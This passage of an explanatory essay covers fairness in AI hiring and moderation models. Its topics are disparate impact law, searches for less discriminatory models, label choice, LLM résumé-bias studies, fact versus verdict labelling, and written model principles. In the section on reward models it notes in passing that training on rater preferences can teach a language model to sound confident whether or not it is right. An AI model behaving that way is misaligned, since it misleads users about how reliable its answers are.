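This is a sensible way to divide the work, and EU law already puts the burden on the defendant. It is harder to reconcile with Title VII, because the third step would be almost redundant if employers had to disprove alternatives at the second. The article's proposal requires only a reasonable search, not proof that no alternative exists, and it cites earlier authorities that considered alternatives at the second step. But no court had ruled on such a duty when the article appeared, so legislation would be a safer basis for it. A firm that searches must also deal with the argument, described earlier, that choosing a model for its racial effects is itself intentional discrimination.

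### Estimating what a large model could achieve

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to help challengers under the existing rules. It estimates whether a better model exists without building one the same size as the firm's. For each gap in selection rates, a model of a given size has a lowest achievable error. Plotting these errors against the gap gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the firm's model lies well above the curve, another model could match its error with a smaller gap.

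Tracing this curve directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula for its shape with seven unknown constants. By their theory, larger models and more data lower the whole curve without changing its shape. A challenger could therefore train a few small models that put different weights on fairness, use them to estimate the constants, and calculate where the curve lies for a model of the firm's size. The challenger would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the sizes of the firm's model and training set, but the firm could keep the model itself secret.

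Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models would be enough, but with seven constants to estimate, seven models leave no spare results for checking the fit. Their own experiment used 100 fairness weights for each model size, with three runs per weight. The data were 10,000 artificial records with 20 features and two groups. The formula matched the curves for models of different sizes closely but not perfectly, and several quite different sets of constants fitted about equally well. They kept the amount of data fixed, so they did not test the predicted effect of changing it.

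The method is promising but not yet strong enough to decide a case. Its estimates could be quite inaccurate for a real hiring model, and courts may not accept them because it is hard to argue that an employer refused to adopt a model that nobody has built. Cen and colleagues suggest a more modest use: persuading a judge to give the challenger more access to the firm's model and data.

### What lenders do

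US lenders have looked for less discriminatory models for longer than most employers, because financial regulators inspect them routinely instead of waiting for complaints. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how this works. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. They mostly attributed this work to inspections, not lawsuits, and one lawyer said the review would not happen without the legal risk.

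The most common search method was "drop-one" analysis, in which analysts remove one feature, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows. This works poorly for complex models, which can use other features in place of the missing one. In the sales example, a model without the career-break column could use the date an applicant's last job ended. A few firms trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

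Other firms would accept no loss in performance. One participant said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people, was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If firms tolerate a loss of that size as a model ages, it is hard to see why a smaller loss should rule out a fairer model. The business side usually made the final decision, and could reject an alternative and accept the legal risk.

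Worries about disparate treatment also limited the search. Many lenders keep information about race from the people who build models, so a separate team tests the model and may have to tell the builders to change it without saying what is wrong. One lender gave its builders a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could use it, fearing that repeated runs would reveal applicants' race indirectly.

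Some lenders compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rate and considered the risk low if the model did not widen the existing gap. That check uses the historical gap as its baseline, so it would not lead anyone to look for a model that narrows the gap.

The participants were not a representative sample and may have described their firms favourably. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact, but if inspections were the main reason lenders searched, many may now search less.

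### Changing the label

All these search methods take the label as fixed. Laufer and colleagues set aside challenges to the label, though they note that a plaintiff could make them. In the mortgage data that Hays and colleagues used, the label is whether the loan was made, which depends partly on the lender's past decision. A search for models that predict this label "equally well" therefore partly selects for models that match the lender's past decisions equally well.

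Requiring alternatives to agree with past decisions can exclude the best one. Suppose the recruiters hired 65 people from group A and 35 from group B, and 60 of those 100 succeeded. A vendor trains a model on those decisions and searches for alternatives that also select 100 people, at least 95 of whom the recruiters chose. Any such model must select at least 60 people from group A and at most 40 from group B, so its impact ratio cannot exceed 0.67, however many models the vendor trains.

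Now suppose the firm trains a model on sales results. It selects 50 people from each group, and 72 of the 100 succeed. This model has no gap and produces more good recruits, but the vendor's search would reject it because a model that takes 50 from each group can share at most 85 choices with the recruiters. Relaxing the tolerance to 85 would accept this model only if it matched the recruiters on all 85, and would also accept many worse models.

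The health-care algorithm described earlier shows the same problem in real data. The model that predicted chronic conditions selected far more Black patients and found more illness than the original, but a search would have discarded it if alternatives had to identify costly patients almost as well as the original did.

Title VII refers to an alternative employment practice, which need not be a model trained on the same label. The firm legitimately needs people who can sell, and agreement with its recruiters matters only as far as it helps to find them. A challenger should therefore be able to propose training the model on sales or replacing it with a structured interview. The firm can fairly object that sales records are expensive to collect or cover too few people, but it should not be able to object that the new model disagrees with its recruiters, because the dispute is about whether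 the recruiters were right.

Changing the label does not always narrow the gap. Li and colleagues' standard model found more successful candidates than the recruiters did, but it cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees by more than half. A firm that changes its label still has to measure the new model's disparity and then search among models trained on the new label for one with a smaller gap.

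## Human judgments as a training target for language models

Like developers of essay-marking software, developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have no outcomes to train on. When someone asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly, the best available label is usually another person's opinion.

### Learning from text and from ratings

Training begins with an enormous collection of human-written text. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. If the writers usually called engineers "he", the model will tend to do so too. The model imitates people much as at St George's, but it copies millions of writers, most of whom did not intend their writing as an example to follow.

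A model that can only continue text is not very useful, so developers also have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They use these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The scores follow the same curve as in the sales firm's screener. If raters prefer confident answers to cautious ones 73% of the time, confident answers will score about one point higher. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, so it will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

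A rater's choice between answers is a decision label. The model learns the raters' preferences rather than imitating their writing, so it may produce answers that no rater could have written. Over many comparisons, the raters' random errors largely cancel out, as the psychologists' did in Goldberg's study, but any shared preference remains. Developers have outcome labels for some tasks, such as whether a computer program passes its tests, but not for moral advice.

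Imitation has still achieved more than many researchers expected. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall the earlier belief that a machine would need a moral theory written in code or a special method for learning values from people's behaviour. Training on text, instructions and human ratings turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning.

### Race and sex in résumé scores

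Language models that copy the people who wrote their training text might also copy those people's prejudices about job applicants. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* with about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from realistic data, then added a name that suggested a race and sex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100. About 35% scored at least 80, a score the researchers treated as a possible cut-off for hiring.

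| Group | Average score compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

If the four groups were the same size, about 33.2% of Black men and 36.3% of Black women would pass, an impact ratio of 0.91. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. An audit of race alone would have found very little, because Black applicants as a whole scored 0.07 points below white applicants. The higher scores for Black women offset the lower scores for Black men.

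The researchers later added four models from 2024. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

The most extensive test of newer models had different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs for race, and all but one also judged about 48,000 pairs for sex. The table shows the results for five of the models. A positive number means that the model favoured white or male names.

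| Model | White minus Black invitation rate | Male minus female invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

Of the 13 models released since the start of 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names (two only weakly) and four showed no clear gap. By contrast, employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 points in the field experiment that Gao and his co-authors used as their template.

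Gao and colleagues think that the oldest model reproduced patterns in its training text, and that developers' later efforts to correct such patterns went too far before settling down. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suspect the same cause. This is plausible, but neither team has shown it, and the claim about older models rests on GPT-3.5 alone. The two large studies disagree about that model, with An's team finding that it favoured women and Gao's that it favoured men. One study asked for a score and the other for a yes or no, and they used different résumés, so an employer can't assume that a published result will hold for its own instructions and applicants.

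An employer that knowingly used a model with a preference in either direction would risk a disparate treatment claim. Names are only one sign of a person's background, so a model that treats names evenly might still mark down applicants for their dialect.

### Asking for a fact and asking for a verdict

Developers who want a model to match human judgment also have to decide what to ask people. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people gave different answers to two questions that should have had the same answer. The researchers wrote four imaginary policies: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog policy, and guidelines for forum comments. Each policy prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or short texts for each policy and hired people to judge them through Amazon's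 Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If someone ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they applied the rule themselves. The average share of people who found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups gave significantly different answers about 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the groups' answers differed significantly for 63%.

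Suppose 12 of 20 people say that a dog is large, but only 8 of another 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. A developer who labels by majority vote will mark the dog as a violation if they use the first group's answers, but not if they use the second group's.

The gap remained even when the researchers told people in the fact group the intended setting. Whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons didn't matter either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging because a wrong verdict is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong description. They did not test this explanation directly.

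They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. In all four settings, the models trained on facts were less accurate and more often reported violations that people did not see. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or throwing away 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching from facts to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while switching to a larger model raised it by only 2.1. However, the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

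A forum that tried to avoid its moderators' prejudices by collecting only facts and applying its rules automatically would probably end up with a model harsher than the moderators it replaced. Balagopalan and her co-authors recommend collecting new verdicts under conditions that limit bias, instead of using either facts alone or historical decisions. A model trained on these verdicts still imitates people, but the developer chooses which people and under what conditions, much as the exam board did with its senior examiners.

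Training a language model on people's verdicts treats those verdicts as the correct answers, which is reasonable if the aim is to apply a rule as people would. But people may give the benefit of the doubt more readily to some groups than to others, and the model would learn that too. A developer can check for this by showing people versions of the same item that differ only in whom it concerns.

### What is likely and what ought to be

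Prejudice affects who gets hired, so an accurate answer to "who is likely to get this job?" may have to consider it, but an answer to "who should get this job?" should not. A model that has learned mainly from descriptions of what people do could give the same answer to both questions.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, built a benchmark to test this. It contains 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a disadvantaged group. The researchers asked six models who was likely to do better and who should do better. They then used another model to classify the answers, and a person who checked 720 of them agreed with 98.8% of its classifications. The main measure is:

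separation = (share of "should" questions with an equal answer) − (share of "likely" questions with an equal answer)

A model scores 1 if it always treats the two people alike when it decides and always predicts a difference when it describes. It scores 0 if it gives the two people the same answer as often when it decides as when it describes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.55. It gave equal answers to about 79% of the "should" questions and 24% of the "likely" ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, and GPT-5.5 scored lowest, at −0.14. A low score does not necessarily mean a model discriminates more. In scenarios where the two people differed in race, GPT-5.5 treated them differently in only 17% of its decisions, compared with 22% for Sonnet. GPT-5.5 scored badly because it almost never predicted that anyone else would treat the two people differently. That could be a failure to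 describe the world, or reasonable caution about guessing.

The instructions also affected the results. In hiring and housing, the "should" question included an instruction to pick one person, so the model could give an equal answer only by disobeying it. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to 0.02. When the models picked someone, all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. *Fragile preferences* reports a similar effect in older models. GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of them. Any firm that has a model compare applicants in pairs should therefore run each pair in both orders.

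Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested standard, since some people think a disadvantaged candidate should win a tie. Their measure also doesn't assess whether the predictions are accurate. Removing words such as "should" and "likely" from a simplified version of the questions changed a model's average by as much as 0.46. The benchmark is still useful because it shows that a model can describe an unfair pattern without recommending it. Training on past decisions alone doesn't teach a model to distinguish describing from recommending, because those decisions also serve as the correct answers.

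### Learning ethics from verdicts

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) tried to teach models ethics directly from people's verdicts. For *SCRUPLES*, they collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other users. One poster had said "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesperson and closed the door, and all seven people who voted blamed the salesperson.

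Lourie and his co-authors wanted to predict what a community would think, not to establish who was right. Many stories divided readers, so the models had to predict how the votes would split, not just which verdict would win. A prediction of 50% is normally ambiguous because it could reflect either uncertainty about readers' opinions or a confident prediction that they are evenly split. The researchers changed the last step of their models to distinguish these cases.

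The best model scored about 0.3, and the researchers estimated the highest achievable score at 0.71. It did much better at choosing the worse of two briefly described actions, scoring 0.78 against a maximum of 0.85. The researchers concluded that complicated stories were harder for the models than basic moral judgments. These scores are too old to be much evidence about current models.

A more accurate model would still have learned only what this forum's users think, and those users were not chosen for their wisdom or to represent the public. They also heard only one side of each story, which may be why they blamed the other person in 54% of a sample of verdicts and the poster in only 30%. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

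Later models learned from much more varied text, but their judgments of social norms may still be closer to some people's than to others'. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models and 100 Americans how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, a quarter of which came from the same Reddit forum. Every model's answers were closest to those of an age group under 40, and eight models' answers were closest to those of people earning $75,000–100,000. This evidence is rough because only 100 people were divided into several groups. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

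A verdict also leaves out the reason for it. Readers might have blamed the salesperson because the visit was uninvited or because they dislike insurance companies. A model trained only on the votes could learn either reason, and its advice about a charity collector at the door would depend on which one it learned.

### Training on stated principles

Developers can instead write down the principles they want a model to follow and explain the reasons for them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganised the description around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI removed much of its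 detailed guidance on style, and it says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, reports that current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them on its principles. It compares this approach with that of Anthropic, which guides its models with a written constitution. In one common version of training on principles, a model reads a principle and picks the one of two draft answers that better follows it. Developers then train on these picks in place of some human ratings.

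Written principles have an advantage over millions of ratings because outsiders can read the principles and object to them. A developer can also correct a bad principle by rewriting it, whereas a preference that raters share may be hard to notice. Training on written principles is closer to the anchored alignment that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker favour than to mimetic alignment.

But a target based on principles still includes human judgment. People at OpenAI wrote the Spec, and its foundation is faithfulness to what people want. Its value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which a model can learn only from what people do and say. If an employer tells a chatbot to shortlist applicants like those the company's recruiters used to choose, faithfulness to the employer's intent favours copying the recruiters. The Spec has a chain of command for resolving conflicts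 between instructions, but the applicants give no instructions, so their protection has to come from the values of harm minimisation and care.

How a model balances those values depends partly on the examples that accompany them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If he is right, a model will probably settle difficult cases using what it learned from text and ratings, so imitation will matter most where the principles are least clear.

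Applying a principle also requires noticing which facts matter. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared the results with lists by professional philosophers. Across 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, but four much smaller models covered 81–86%, so the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. When the models analysed the dilemmas in their own words, the leading ones scored only about 70% against the philosophers' lists, and the smaller ones scored 53–58%.

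### A moderation model

Suppose a forum bans insults and trains a model on its moderators' past removals. Title VII does not cover this, but the forum can still ask the three questions an employer faces under that law: whom a pattern in the removals burdens, what purpose the pattern serves, and whether an alternative would serve that purpose equally well.

To compare how often the model removes posts from different groups, the forum runs it on 1,000 posts in a minority dialect and 1,000 in standard English. The model removes 120 of the dialect posts and 60 of the standard English posts, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.7). If the forum treats a post that stays up as selected, the impact ratio is 0.88 / 0.94, or 0.94, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule even though people who write in the dialect lose posts twice as often.

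The forum then has to show that the extra removals serve its purpose of reducing insults. The moderators may have recognised insults that an outsider would miss, or they may have mistaken friendly slang for abuse. The model's agreement with them is not evidence of which happened. The forum could ask five people who know the dialect to read each post in its original conversation, without the author's name, and say whether it breaks the rule. At 30 seconds per judgment, 2,000 posts would take about 83 hours in total. The forum should not just ask whether a post contains harsh language, because Balagopalan's results suggest that people would probably report more violations that way.

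If the panel finds 60 insults in each set and the model removed all 120, then the other 60 dialect posts it removed were harmless, and the pattern has no justification. If the panel instead finds 110 insults among the dialect posts, that would justify most of the gap.

The forum can also look for a better training target:

| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past removals | What moderators decided | Repeats any prejudice the moderators shared |
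| User reports | What readers complained about | Some groups may attract more complaints for the same words |
| Successful appeals | Which removals the forum reversed | Covers only people who bothered to appeal |
| New panel verdicts | Whether informed readers think a post breaks the rule | Costs more, and the panel may share a prejudice too |

Suppose a model trained on new panel verdicts removes 70 posts from each set, 55 of them insults, so the removal rate is the same for both groups. In total, it misses 10 more insults than the old model and wrongly removes 30 fewer posts, although writers of standard English now lose 15 harmless posts where they had lost none. The new model is better overall unless the forum thinks missing an insult is more than three times as bad as removing a harmless post.

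### Where the analogy fails

An employer can usually explain what its hiring decisions are for by pointing to its business. An insurance firm, for example, can estimate what a bad hire costs. A forum's members may disagree about what moderation is for, since people who receive a lot of abuse may want strict rules and people whose posts are often removed may want lenient ones. The owner can choose a purpose, but members who reject it will not accept that it justifies the burden on them. The disagreement is wider for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users belong to many communities with different norms.

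Hiring also has a defined pool of applicants, whereas the forum can count only the posts it receives, not those that people gave up writing after earlier removals. The forum rarely has data on its users' race, so it has to rely on a proxy such as dialect. Comparing removal rates across authors also leaves out the people their posts insult. If moderators were slow to remove insults aimed at one religious group, the removal rates for authors could be equal while that group bore most of the harm. With a chatbot, there may be no selection. Someone who asks whether it was rude to close the door on the salesperson isn't competing with anyone for a favourable answer, and the salesperson, who might suffer from a bad answer, isn't part of the conversation.

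The lack of a measurable outcome is harder to overcome. Once moderators remove a post, nobody can observe how readers would have reacted to it. The forum could keep a random sample of borderline posts and see whether readers leave the site, much as a firm might interview a few applicants whom its model would reject. That would measure how much readers dislike the posts rather than whether the posts break the rule, and readers may dislike a harmless post because of who wrote it.

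These difficulties depend more on how people use a model than on how developers trained it. An employer that screens résumés with a chatbot has applicants, a job to fill and records of performance, so the legal test applies to it directly. The forum is an intermediate case, because it has a written rule and can compare different readers' verdicts on the same posts. If people who use the dialect and people who don't still disagree about 300 of the 2,000 posts after reading the same rule and conversations, collecting more such labels will not show who is right. The forum will have to decide whose reading to train on and explain its choice to its members.
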